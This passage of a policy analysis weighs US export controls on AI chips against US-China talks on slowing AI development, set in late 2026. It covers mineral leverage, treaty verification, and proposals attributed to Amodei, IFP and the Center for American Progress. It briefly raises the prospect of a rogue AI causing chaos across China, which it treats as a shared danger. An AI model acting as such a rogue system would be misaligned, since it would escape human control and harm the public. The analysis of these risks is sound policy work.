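| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | None announced, though the presidents reached an oral understanding on military AI |

None of the measures the two countries have accepted would slow either of them down. Bessent said the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". An incident channel and a promise to keep people in charge of weapons constrain a leader and a follower equally little, whether the gap is four months or 24. The two countries have not yet negotiated over pacing, so the record so far cannot show which size of lead helps such a negotiation.

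### Whether controls and talks work against each other

Export controls give Beijing a reason to bargain, and it may offer something in return for relief. The cloud rule came out days before the Shenzhen summit, but Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, which Chinese leaders rarely do. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

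But the US can't trade away controls it regards as permanent, and lifting a control shortens its lead. Suppose Washington restored China's access to rented chips in return for a verified agreement that both countries would develop AI at half speed for a year. At IFP's rate, the US would give up about 1.3 months of lead. If it slowed to half speed for a year without China, it would lose six months. The trade would be a good one if China kept to the agreement.

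The H200 also gave the US little leverage. Washington allowed its sale and received a tariff, but no announced limit on Chinese AI, and Beijing then blocked most of the deliveries. China would presumably concede more for restricted goods it wants more, such as rented Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment, but supplying them would also reduce the US lead more.

Export controls can also persuade Beijing that a slowdown is another form of containment, as many Chinese commentators already believe. China's Commerce Ministry said the cloud rule violated understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*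 (2026)). That fairly describes American policy, and Bessent has more or less confirmed it. CCTV's demand to separate security threats from competition looks like an attempt to resist this combination.

Export controls and talks with China have coexisted so far. Four days after the cloud rule came out, Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI, and China did not leave the talks. Small agreements can evidently survive new controls. A deal to slow development would require far more of China, because slowing down while short of chips would also mean giving up part of its chance to catch up.

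China has leverage of its own. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, and is also the leading producer of germanium. Gallium and germanium are used in semiconductors and military equipment. In December 2024, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US in response to American chip controls. During the 2025 trade war it also restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and this helped make Washington back down. The two sides then suspended many of their restrictions under a truce.

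On 24 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the minerals ban, but only to 27 January (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). The wider truce, including the pause on new rare earth controls, expires on 10 January, and public comments on the cloud rule close on 19 January. Washington has also announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. If it enforces the cloud rule strictly, it risks losing minerals that its own chip and weapons makers need. China's leverage is limited, because American companies kept building data centres throughout the 11 months the ban was in force, and China would also lose the tariff relief. Still, the risk gives US officials a reason to enforce the rule loosely, which forecasts that assume strict controls leave out.

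Export controls can also make a future treaty with China harder to verify. The US can keep some record of where Nvidia's chips go, and IFP recommends that BIS keep tracking those sales. The US has much less information about chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China. The more controls push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, the harder it is to count the compute that a treaty would limit.

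### Proposals that use both

Amodei, IFP and the Center for American Progress all want the US to stay competitive and hold talks with China, but they combine these goals in different ways.

| | Chips and copying | What they seek from Beijing | If Beijing refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation | Coordination as far as each side can verify it | American companies slow down within their lead |
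| IFP | Stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and help against distillation | Joint guidelines on rapid AI progress, and preparation for verification | Most of the preparations remain useful |
| Center for American Progress | Keeps these disputes out of the AI talks | Talks on pacing, starting with a narrow definition of shared threats | Other countries, companies and scientists keep the subject alive |

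Amodei's plan depends most on the lead, because the lead's size limits what companies in democracies can do before China agrees to anything. The plan also faces the most difficulty with Beijing, because Amodei calls for both restraint and tighter export controls. He would answer that a follower has little reason to agree until it sees that it cannot overtake the leader. That might be true of a government choosing between a deal and a race it expects to lose, but it is less convincing if the follower can wait, build its own chips and accept second place in the meantime.

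IFP asks for less and relies on fewer predictions. It chose measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research is not dangerous. Better monitoring of compute abroad, for example, would help catch smugglers now and verify a treaty later. IFP wants the government to use the existing AI dialogue to write guidelines with China and prepare ways to verify them, but it leaves open whether either country should slow down. This makes the plan easier to adopt, but it also means the US could carry it out in full and still have no agreement to verify.

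The Center for American Progress argues for talks with China without relying on a forecast of the US lead. It says the two governments need only a shared fear, and that the Communist Party has reason to fear a rogue AI causing chaos across China. It thinks Beijing probably worries more about an American company rushing out an unsafe model than about Chinese developers, whom Beijing believes it controls. The Center proposes that the US start with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from the Chinese side. It also supports publishing US research on alignment and control even if China doesn't publish its own, because a safer Chinese model also protects Americans.

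Keeping chips out of the talks would be difficult. Bessent led the American side of the AI talks, and his department helped write the cloud rule, so Chinese negotiators would be discussing shared dangers with one of the people responsible for restricting their chips. One advantage is that an official with authority over both the AI talks and chip restrictions could trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they are due to discuss tariffs and the future of the truce.
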